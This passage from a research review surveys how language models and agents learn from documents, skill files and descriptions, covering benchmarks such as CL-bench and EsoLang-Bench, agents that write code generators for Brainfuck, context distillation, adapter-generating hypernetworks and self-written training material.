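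The lists at least partly covered 94% of the rubrics with a clear classification. They also covered 83% of the rubrics that the model still failed after all four steps. In these cases the model had written down the requirement, but its answer did not satisfy it.

Asking a model to revise its answer can also introduce errors into parts that were right. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model first list the requirements its draft has met, the facts it has confirmed, what it may have missed and what may be wrong. The model then leaves the first two alone and revises only the last two. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, improved from 9.6% to 13.9% with this method. It reached 10.5% with ordinary self-revision, and 11.1% with the method minus the lists of what to leave alone.

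Two other approaches prepare the model before it answers. *From Context to Skills* has a model turn the document into written skills. *Context-CoT* (2026) trains a small model on examples of step-by-step reasoning from a document. Training the same model on the answers alone helped only slightly, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from the reasoning.

*PEEK* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work on several tasks about the same document. The agent keeps the document outside its context and writes code to inspect it. After a task, the system updates a short map of what the document contains, where things are and which facts have proved useful. The map is limited to 1,024 tokens and stays in the agent's context for the next task.

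| Method | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| List requirements, answer, check, repair | GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Write skills from the document first | GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| Revise only the doubtful parts | Qwen3.5-9B | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Train on reasoning from documents | Qwen3.5-4B | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| Keep a map between tasks | GPT-5-mini, as an agent | 14% | 26% |
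| Keep a map between tasks | GPT-5.5, as an agent | 32% | 38% |

Each pair of scores shows what a method added, but scores from different studies aren't comparable. Jin and colleagues used a different judge model, which marked each rubric separately three times. All the solving rates that Gu and colleagues report are even numbers, so they probably used a sample of about 50 tasks, which would make GPT-5.5's gain of 6 points a gain of three tasks. With the map, GPT-5.5 passed 65.6% of rubrics, a smaller share than GPT-5.1 passed on the full test, although it solved a larger share of tasks. The 38% is therefore weak evidence of progress since February.

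By May 2026, the public CL-bench leaderboard included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tested without any special method. Gu and colleagues describe their GPT-5-mini agent, which scored 26%, as competitive with those entries. This suggests that the best models of that spring did not score much higher than GPT-5.1. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

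### Everyday records and images

*CL-bench Life* replaces expert documents with everyday records, such as group chats, personal notes, bank statements and workout logs. It has 405 tasks with an average of 13.2 rubrics each. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. Without the records, GPT-5.4 scored 1.7%.

Strict scoring affects the results here too, since GPT-5.4 satisfied at least 60% of the rubrics on about 77% of tasks but all of them on only 19%. It was also inconsistent, solving many tasks on some attempts but not others.

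Misusing these records was a bigger problem than ignoring them. GPT-5.4 misused information in 79.7% of its failures, ignored information in 36.0%, and broke a format rule in 13.2%. In one task about a group chat, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that Alice was the senior person because she had created the channel and written its rules. Clara made the final decisions, so the model had the reporting lines backwards, even though all the facts were available to it.

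Record length had no consistent effect once models could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 did best on the longest records, solving 23.1% of tasks with records above 32,000 tokens. This is further evidence that the decline on CL-bench comes partly from what long documents contain rather than from their length alone. A long rulebook keeps adding new rules, while a year of workout logs repeats the same kind of entry.

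*CL-bench Life* mostly tests how well models interpret evidence, since a bank statement doesn't teach anyone how to do a task. It is less relevant to the chemistry reader than the original test. Tencent has an interest in both tests because it makes language models and, according to its *Hy3 preview* page, built the tests from its own business scenarios. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, though, as Tencent's models came sixth on the original test and fourth on *CL-bench Life*.

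*CLBench-V* extends the idea to documents with images, such as scientific figures, financial reports and maps. Some of its 3,443 items were converted from existing public tests, which makes contamination more likely. The best of six models scored 0.28 overall. One model was best at finding evidence and learning new knowledge, and another at applying new information, so these may be partly separate abilities.

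### How much the models learned

Dou and colleagues call the performance of current models "remarkably poor", but they also argue that solving any of these tasks shows a "nascent capacity" for learning from context, since the tasks involve material such as a completely fictional legal system. In one successful case, Gemini 3 Pro used a video transcript to explain the formula 2 × 21 × 13 + 1 = 547 and correctly justified each number. This is quite close to a student learning from a recorded lecture.

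GPT-5.1's score of under 1% in the no-text control supports this argument less firmly than it seems to. The all-or-nothing rule also lowers this score, because a model could know most of the content and still miss a format rule that only the document states. Nobody could solve the electron task without the measurements in its document, however much physics they knew. The control shows that the tasks depend on their documents, but not that the knowledge in the documents is new to the model.

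The same problem makes GPT-5.1's 76.0% on individual rubrics hard to interpret. The model could surely have passed some of those rubrics without the document, but Dou and colleagues report the no-text result only for whole tasks. A no-text result for each rubric would show how much of the 76.0% came from reading the document.

Even so, "nascent" seems too modest. A model that satisfies about three quarters of the experts' requirements has probably learned a good deal from the text, even if some of those requirements were easy. It isn't reliable, but whether that matters depends on the task. A drone operator can't use a workflow that leaves out the airspace request, so the strict score is right for that task. But a teacher wouldn't give zero to a chemistry student who got three quarters of the marks on an exercise, because the student has clearly learned something from the chapter.

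A more direct test of the textbook case would give models and students the same chapter on altered chemistry and the same end-of-chapter exercises. It would award marks for each part of an answer and omit format rules unrelated to chemistry. It would also score exercises that resemble a worked example separately from those covered only by the chapter's explanations.

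## Writing and testing programs to carry out an unfamiliar task

The models that Dou and colleagues tested read a document and then answered, without being able to try anything out. An agent is a language model that can check its work by running in a loop. It reads the description, writes code or notes, runs the code, reads the output or error message, and revises. This process can reveal information that the description left out or the model overlooked, so an agent learns from its own attempts as well as from the instructions.

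### One cycle in Brainfuck

Brainfuck is a programming language from 1993, which Urban Müller created as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. A program works on a long row of cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255 and starts at 0, and the program is always positioned at one of them. There are eight commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | move one cell to the right or left |
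| `+` and `-` | add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` | read one character of input and store its code in the current cell |
| `.` | print the character whose code is in the current cell |
| `[` and `]` | repeat the commands in between until the current cell is 0 |

Every character has a code. The codes for the digits run from 48 for "0" to 57 for "9".

Suppose an agent has to read two digits typed together, such as 34, and print their sum. In this invented example, it goes through five steps:

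1. It writes `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads the digits into two neighbouring cells, moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time, and prints the result.
2. It runs the program on 34 and gets "g" instead of 7.
3. It works out why. The codes for 3 and 4 are 51 and 52, which add up to 103, the code for "g". Both codes include an extra 48, and the printed digit should include only one.
4. It changes the program to `,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.`, in which a new loop subtracts 8 six times. Now 34 gives 7.
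5. It tries 58 and gets "=" instead of 13.

The program can print only one character, so the agent next has to split the sum into tens and units, which takes a much longer program. The agent could have avoided the first mistake by using the list of commands, which includes the fact that `,` stores a code. Running the program showed the agent which rule it had neglected.

### Eighty problems in rare languages

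Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, first released in March 2026, tested how well models can program in languages like this. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding prime factors, and asked for solutions in five languages:

- Brainfuck
- Befunge-98, whose programs are grids of characters that the computer can read in any of four directions
- Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count
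- Unlambda, which has functions but no variables
- Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays

Each prompt included documentation for the language, and a solution counted only if it passed all six tests. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and two other models missed one problem in each language. The next table compares these results with the best score of any model in the rare languages, and shows how many projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are tagged with each language.

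| Language | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In rare languages, no model solved any problem outside the 20 easiest. Giving the models three solved examples made no significant difference (p = 0.505). Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the gain calculated from their printed scores is only about a quarter of a point.

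Models scored best when they could revise their program up to five times after seeing the test inputs, the expected outputs and what the program had printed. With these revisions, GPT-5.4 solved nine problems instead of two in Befunge-98, and five instead of two in Brainfuck. Adding a second model that explained the errors in words did not help further.

In a conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra concluded that in-context learning "primarily activates training priors rather than enabling genuine learning". On this view, a model can use the documentation and examples to draw on what it already knows about Python, but not to learn Brainfuck.

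The documentation was probably not the main obstacle, because one of the researchers had used it to solve most of the problems correctly, although the researcher could run each draft as often as necessary. The materials may also have contained mistakes. A sample Shakespeare program in the paper includes the line "You are 72", which the researchers' later reference card for the language lists as invalid.

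The zero for Whitespace is especially hard to interpret. According to a list in the paper, the demonstrations for each language were solutions to three of the 80 test problems, so a model could apparently have scored 3.8% by copying them, yet every model scored zero. The models tended to add visible text, such as an introduction in English, even when told not to. The score may therefore reflect the difficulty of replying in invisible characters more than the difficulty of learning the language.

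These languages do appear in training data, though rarely. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and two thousand tagged projects are far more than anyone needs to learn them. A model might fail at Brainfuck because it has seen little of it or because long Brainfuck programs are hard to write, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

### The same languages with tools

A follow-up in June 2026 made the first explanation look much less likely. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six agents in all the languages except Unlambda. The agents could edit files and run programs as often as they liked, and they kept their files from one problem to the next. They could submit three answers per problem. They learned how many of the hidden tests each answer had passed, but not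 what the tests were. These are the shares of problems they solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
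| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The scores hardly changed when Sharma and colleagues repeated the test. The agents' scores differ much more on this test than on ordinary programming tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from Python projects, all six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6%.

GPT-5.4 and Opus often wrote a Python program, called a generator, to print the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing that code directly. In GPT-5.4's generator, for example, one command adds a number to a named cell. The generator works out how many `>` or `<` symbols are needed to reach that cell and prints them, followed by the right number of plus signs. The agent can then reason in terms of "the total" or "the carry digit" while Python keeps track of each cell's position in the row.

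Opus switched to this method on the fourth problem, adding two integers that may be negative or have several digits. Its first program was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a generator that stored each number as a sign and decimal digits, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed every test. Opus reused the generator for later problems.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the generators mattered by banning them. Opus then solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. When generators were allowed only in JavaScript or only in Rust, rather than in Python, GPT-5.4 still solved 77 and 79 problems, and Opus solved at most nine fewer than before. Sharma and colleagues report on their project page that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare. The ban also removed the agents' access to the command line, so some of the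 drop may come from losing other useful tools, such as scripts for running many tests at once.

Together, the two studies show how GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score depended on what it could do:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Answer once | 2 |
| Revise up to five times with the test results | 5 |
| Run programs freely, without a generator | 29 |
| Run programs freely and use a generator | 79 |

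Among other differences, the follow-up's description was a one-page reference card that listed common mistakes, including the one about character codes. But both studies used the same model, so the low scores in March can't mean that it was unable to learn Brainfuck's rules from a description or recall them. Its main difficulty was writing a long program correctly without running it.

An agent can use an error message only if it can work out what caused the error, so extra runs don't help every agent. When Sharma and colleagues varied the limit on runs from three per problem to none, Opus improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Haiku stayed near zero.

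### Advice in words and advice as code

The weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build a working one. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma and colleagues condensed Opus's reasoning into written advice that the agent should "treat Python as a compiler, not a scratchpad", store numbers as decimal digits, test many kinds of input, and correct the generator instead of its output.

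In a second condition, agents got the advice and a small library of code. The Brainfuck library had functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to any of the problems. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 80:

| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
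| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently needed working components more than they needed the idea. Their advice was clear but not yet executable. Mostow's FOO tried to make such advice executable for the game of Hearts. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's own score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98.

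The Befunge-98 result is a little surprising because that library contained only a simulator for running Befunge-98 programs, which the agents could already do. Having the simulator as ordinary Python may have made it easier to test many inputs at once. Its source code also specifies exactly what each command does, so it may have served as a more precise description of the language.

Words can still help some models. GPT-5.4 and Opus started with the same reference card as the others and built their own generators without any advice, while Haiku couldn't use even the finished parts. What a description leaves out may be easy for one model to work out and impossible for another.

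### Whether routing round a language counts as learning it

Someone could object that these agents never learned Brainfuck. They wrote Python, which they already knew, and did much worse when they had to write Brainfuck directly. The idea of a generator may not be new to them either, since published programs translate other languages into Brainfuck.

But a generator works only if its author understands the target language well enough to write correct Brainfuck for operations such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. If the copying routine leaves the pointer one cell off, nearly everything built on it will fail. The generator reduces the new language to a few small pieces that the agent can test thoroughly, and Python combines them. This is composition from familiar steps, except that the agent has to make some of the steps itself.

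Base-9 addition is similar. To add 14 and 25 in base 9, a person can convert them to 13 and 23 in base 10, add these to get 36, and convert back to 40. This person understands what base-9 numbers mean and gets the right answer, but can't yet add in base 9 directly. It seems reasonable to say that the agents likewise understood the rules well enough to write working programs, which is what the task required, but were not fluent in them.

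It is less clear whether they learned those rules from the description. Neither study reports a control test without the text, so they don't show how many problems GPT-5.4 would have solved without the reference card. It might have already learned Brainfuck in training, or worked out the commands by experiment. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the agents, and they suggest inventing a language for future tests.

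The method also depends on a source of correct feedback, such as a programming language's interpreter. A chapter on altered chemistry has no equivalent. An agent could write its own simulator from the chapter's rules and use it to avoid arithmetic mistakes, but the simulator would contain any misunderstanding the agent had of the chapter.

### Skill files

Developers now routinely give agents written advice in the form of skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions for a kind of task, such as analysing a company's financial filings, and sometimes scripts, templates and reference material. The agent can load the skill when it seems relevant to a task. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million published skills, whose instruction files were typically about 1,200 tokens long.

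Li and colleagues measured how much skills help on 87 professional tasks, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. On each task, they tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, both with and without skills written by people. The skills had to cover a class of problems and could not contain the answer. A program checked the results.

Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

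$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{score with skills} - \text{score without}}{100\% - \text{score without}}$$

| Agent | Without skills | With skills | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 38.1% |
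| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 25.5% |

All 18 improved. Scores rose most in natural science (by 28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), perhaps because models had already learned more of the procedures for those two fields in training. But the average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates how much skills help in general, because Li and colleagues left out candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

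The average score fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate method, replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or led it to use a tool it couldn't debug. But the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at a task, so several of these losses could be due to chance.

Short skills seemed to work better than long ones. Those of standard length raised scores by 21.5 points and the most comprehensive ones by 0.7. This may be partly because harder tasks came with longer skills. Li and colleagues found that the helpful skills in the ten tasks with the largest gains often contained working scripts, exact file formats and warnings about oddities in the data. This fits the Brainfuck result and means that the gains don't come from words alone.

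Agents did worse when they first had to write their own skills than when they had no skills. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 8.1 points lower, GPT-5.5 in Codex 11.3 points lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI 11.5 points lower. Some never opened the files they had written, and some followed wrong instructions that they had written with confidence. In *From Context to Skills*, by contrast, self-written skills helped on CL-bench, where the model was summarising a document that contained information it lacked, whereas an agent with no such document can only write down what it already believes.

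Later papers use different versions of the test. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of its 87 tasks appear in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have changed, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. A survey, *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), lists several newer tests, including SWE-Skills-Bench, which compares results with and without 49 public skills on about 565 software tasks.

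### Building a skill from a task description

Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, tried to produce a useful skill when the user supplies only a description, such as "I want a model that reads a passage and answers questions about it." Their system works as follows:

1. A model turns the description into a specification of the input, the answer format and the way to judge answers. It also writes a short first version of the skill.
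2. The system searches an online catalogue of datasets and Wikipedia for suitable material. It converts what it finds into practice questions with answers, or has a model write new ones.
3. The target model attempts some of the questions using the skill. GPT-5.5 looks at its mistakes and proposes changes to the skill.
4. The target model tries the old and new versions on fresh questions, and the system decides whether to keep the change.
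5. At the end, the system compares all the versions it has kept on questions it had set aside, and exports the best one.

In step 4, let $w$ be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the new version, and $l$ the number it gets right only with the old one. The system keeps the change if $w$ is larger than $l$ and

$$\frac{|w - l| - 1}{\sqrt{w + l}} \geq 1$$

A change passes if it wins 12 questions and loses 6, which scores about 1.18, but fails if it wins 10 and loses 6, which scores 0.75. The test is lenient enough that roughly one useless change in ten would pass by luck, which is a good reason for the final comparison in step 5.

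Ni and colleagues tried this with five models on factual questions (SearchQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD), competition mathematics (AIME) and spreadsheet editing. GPT-5.5 scored as follows:

| Skill | SearchQA | SQuAD | AIME | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 65.1% | 52.5% | 26.6% |
| Published skill | 85.5% | 51.2% | 91.4% | 26.4% |
| Written once by Qwen3-32B | 87.6% | 42.5% | 88.3% | 27.6% |
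| Prompt2Skill | 86.8% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 26.3% |

Across all the models and tasks, Prompt2Skill raised scores by an average of 10.8 points. Ni and colleagues report no significant drops, although 4 of the 19 scores were lower than without a skill. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 83.9% on SearchQA and from 29.7% to 26.9% on spreadsheets. Skills that nobody had tested on the target model were riskier. A published skill lowered a very small Llama model's score on SQuAD from 20.7% to 4.8%, whereas Prompt2Skill raised it to 49.2%.

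Most of these gains probably don't come from teaching the models anything new. GPT-5.5 could clearly already do competition mathematics, since three very different skills all brought its score above 86%. On SQuAD, an answer has to match the expected wording, so a skill can help a lot just by getting the model to answer in the right form.

The system also learns differently from the chemistry reader, because it uses the description to find solved examples and then practises on them. Finding examples is easy for question answering, which has many datasets. For an unfamiliar task, the system would have to write its own questions and answers. It keeps a question it has written only if the target model's answer agrees with its own, and it rejects any dataset on which the model fails every sampled question. These checks remove faulty questions, but when the model can't yet do the task, they would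 also remove the questions it most needs to practise.

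## Keeping what was learned from a description

A language model that answers from a text in its context loses that text when the conversation ends, and the next user has to supply it again. Developers can avoid this by changing the model's weights so that it no longer needs the text, or by saving the text, or notes on it, and adding them to the context each time. Changing the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned earlier.

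### Training on the text itself

The simplest way to change the weights is to continue pretraining on the new text, which produces a model with slightly different weights.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could learn a behaviour from a description alone. GPT-3 was trained on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The training data contained no examples of either behaviour. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question without repeating the description, and the model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

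After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time. The untrained model scored 2%, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, a model had to combine facts from two documents, and the best score was 9%.

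Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, so acting on them was harder. A model that can reason in writing might do better, because it could write down the description and then follow it. The tasks were familiar, such as writing German, so the experiment did not test whether a model could learn a new ability.

A description can also help a model learn from practice. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model for writing positive film reviews, and gave it about ten times as much for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. A model previously trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while one that had not seen them never found the larger reward.

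Later results are mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested whether training on descriptions of a chatbot makes it easier to train a model to behave like that chatbot, and found no significant difference for GPT-4o mini. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) reports that models can learn to carry out behaviours from symbolic descriptions, given suitably selected training data. According to its subtitle, one instruction is worth 100 examples. Models can also learn to describe behaviour they were trained on. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which models trained to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risky.

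### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a text as it would have answered with it. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets the question and the text. The copy in training, the student, gets only the question. Training reduces the difference between their probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_y p(y \mid \text{question}, \text{text}) \, \ln \frac{p(y \mid \text{question}, \text{text})}{q(y \mid \text{question})}$$

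Here $p$ is the teacher's probability for each possible next token $y$, and $q$ is the student's.

For example, a question might ask how many hydrogens a chain of five carbons holds in the altered chemistry where carbon makes three bonds. If each answer is one token, and the teacher gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 12 a probability of 0.1 while the student gives the reverse, the loss is about 1.76. If training brings the student to 0.8 for 7 and 0.2 for 12, the loss falls to about 0.04.

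In this example, the context limits the rule about three bonds to the exercise. A student that has learned the rule might also apply it when someone asks about real pentane, unless the training questions make clear which chemistry they are about. Similarly, after its reinforcement learning, the film reviewer tended to write in German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

Distillation needs many questions, and a textbook chapter has only a few. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, generate them from the text and just three sample questions:

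1. A model splits the text into separate rules or facts.
2. It picks a few that belong together and writes a question to which they apply.
3. It goes through the whole list and marks every rule the question needs.
4. The teacher answers with only those rules in its context.
5. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities without any rules.

One test used 30 discount rules for a shop, such as 15% off for senior citizens who spend at least $50, and the model had to work out the price of a basket. Qwen3-8B got 3% of prices right after ordinary distillation on the three sample questions. With 8,000 generated questions, it got 30% right if the teacher was given all the rules and 36% if the teacher was given only the relevant ones. The trained model also did better than the original model with all 30 rules in its context, probably because another step of the program had already worked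 out which rules applied.

Still, 36% means nearly two thirds of the prices were wrong. The method also depends on a teacher that can use the text. Llama 3.1 8B got 4.5% of prices right with the rules in its context and 3.4% after training.

Training on the grammar book and its examples raised the score for translation from Kalamang from 15.88 to 24.48 on a measure of character overlap. Asawa and colleagues say in one place that this result matches that of a model with the book in its context, and in another that it falls short.

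In this form of distillation, the student learns from answers the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore have the student write each answer without the text. The teacher, which is given the text, then computes probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

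They tried this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. They had removed some of the rules, and the model used its earlier games to write notes on how to play.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Games won |
|---|---|
| No notes | 9.4% |
| Notes in the context | 48.4% |
| Ordinary distillation, notes removed | 51.6% |
| Student writes its own answers, notes removed | 53.9% |

The model clearly kept what it had gained from the notes. The differences among the last three rows are less certain, because there were only 128 test games and the new method beat ordinary distillation by only three. The trained versions had also practised on more games, and Ye and colleagues selected the saved version with the highest test score.

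The models forgot little. The Sokoban model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints, went from 82.8% to 82.4%. In a simpler game, a smaller model fell from 67.3% to 66.7% with the new method and to 65.4% with ordinary distillation. But each model learned from only one set of notes, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen after many sets. Training was also fragile. The Sokoban score was 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student instead of staying frozen.

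*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines success as a model that behaves as if the text were still in its context. By that standard, putting the text back there should make no difference. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that doing so often lowers a trained model's performance, even on questions the model can answer without the text.

### Generating weight changes from a description

Distillation has to run again for every new text. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, can avoid this. An early example is *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021), which used a hypernetwork to produce small extra modules for a language model from a task description.

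Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, generate a LoRA, or low-rank adapter. This is a compact correction to a large table of weights $W$:

$$W' = W + B^{\top} A$$

$A$ and $B$ each have eight rows. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536. The adapters for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, had 3.4 million numbers in all.

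A language model first converts the description into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes this list, along with a label for the part of Mistral to be changed, and outputs the adapter's $A$ and $B$. During training, Charakorn and colleagues attached each adapter to Mistral, measured its loss on solved examples of the described task, and adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce that loss. They used 479 tasks from the collection by Wang and colleagues, with 128 descriptions of each. After training, the hypernetwork could produce an adapter for a new description in a single pass, without examples.

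These are average scores on ten benchmarks outside the training set:

| Version of Mistral-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Description in the prompt | 60.6% |
| Three solved examples in the prompt | 61.0% |
| One adapter trained on all the tasks | 66.3% |
| Adapter generated from the description | 67.7% |

The generated adapters beat the unchanged model by 11.9 points, but an adapter that used no description of the new task gained 10.5. The description therefore seems to have added only about 1.4 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark, the science quiz OpenBookQA.

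The tests were also fairly close to the training tasks. Charakorn and colleagues removed ten datasets that overlapped with the benchmarks, but they note that most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, like much of the training data, and that two resemble a particular training task. The two programming benchmarks were much less similar, because no training task involved writing code. The generated adapters scored 51.9% on one, compared with 48.1% for the shared adapter, and 39.2% on the other, compared with 39.6%.

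The hypernetwork responds to the description. In a version trained to reproduce adapters for nine known tasks, replacing the descriptions with those of other tasks lowered the average score from 73.3% to 51.4%. Random strings of characters gave 63.5%, so a wrong description did more harm than a meaningless one. This is good evidence that a description can select an adapter the hypernetwork has learned to reproduce, but not that the hypernetwork can create a new skill from a description.

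Later systems apply the idea to longer or more varied texts. *Doc-to-LoRA* converts documents, *Parametric Skills* (2026) converts skill files like those developers give to agents, and *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent repeatedly from a supervisor's comments.

### A correction computed from one sentence

*From Trajectories to Instructions* (Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi, 2026) uses a similar method for a small network that acts in a grid of rooms. The paper starts from meta-learning, training a network on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The standard method, MAML, learns shared weights that need only a small adjustment for each task. To find that adjustment, the network has to attempt the new task and learn from its rewards.

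Singla and colleagues compute the adjustment from the instruction instead:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \delta \, f_\phi(\text{sentence})$$

Here $\theta$ is the shared weights, $\delta$ sets the size of the step, and $f_\phi$ converts the sentence into a correction for every weight. An existing language model with fixed weights first turns the sentence into numbers, and a trainable network turns those into the correction. The adapted network then attempts the task, and training uses the resulting rewards to improve both $\theta$ and $f_\phi$. After training, the network needs only the sentence to adapt to a new task.

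The next table shows the average number of steps on held-out tasks in four of the seven environments. Fewer steps are better, and the averages include failed attempts.

| Environment | Correction from the sentence | Shared weights only | Sentence as ordinary input | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 44 | 59 | 73 | 44 |
| PickupDist | 194 | 264 | 358 | 287 |
| GoToOpen | 579 | 658 | 659 | 638 |
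| OpenDoor | 204 | 451 | 463 | 561 |

The "shared weights only" figures come from a separate run in which the full method scored about the same as it did here. Every environment was harder without the correction, so the sentence provided useful information. MAML had to find the goal by trial and error, with no reward until it succeeded, so the network that received the sentence as ordinary input is a fairer comparison. The correction also did better than that network, although the improvement on GoToOpen was small compared with the variation between attempts.

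The held-out tasks came from the same environments as the training tasks, and the instructions followed fixed templates that named things such as an object, a colour or a place to go. This is much closer to Riveland and Pouget's network recombining "weaker" and "channel 1" than to learning from a chapter. Singla and colleagues say that less tidy language has yet to be tested.

Both this method and Text-to-LoRA adapt to a new task without changing the shared weights, so one correction cannot erase another. But each correction covers a single task, so the system has to load the right one again to use what it learned from an earlier description. Neither set of experiments shows how to combine several corrections the way a course combines lessons.

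### Models that write their own training material

Students often rewrite a lecture in their own words before an exam. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that trains a model to do this for itself. It has an inner loop that updates the weights and an outer loop that improves the training material:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
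2. The program trains an adapter on what the model wrote.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop compares several lists for the same passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and short passages from SQuAD, a reading test. These are the shares of questions that the model answered correctly without the passage:

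| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, just as repeating the chatbot descriptions had almost none on GPT-3. Restating the content helped in both experiments, possibly because a model learns a sentence in the form in which it appears. Berglund and colleagues noticed that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not become more likely to supply the name when a prompt began with the office.

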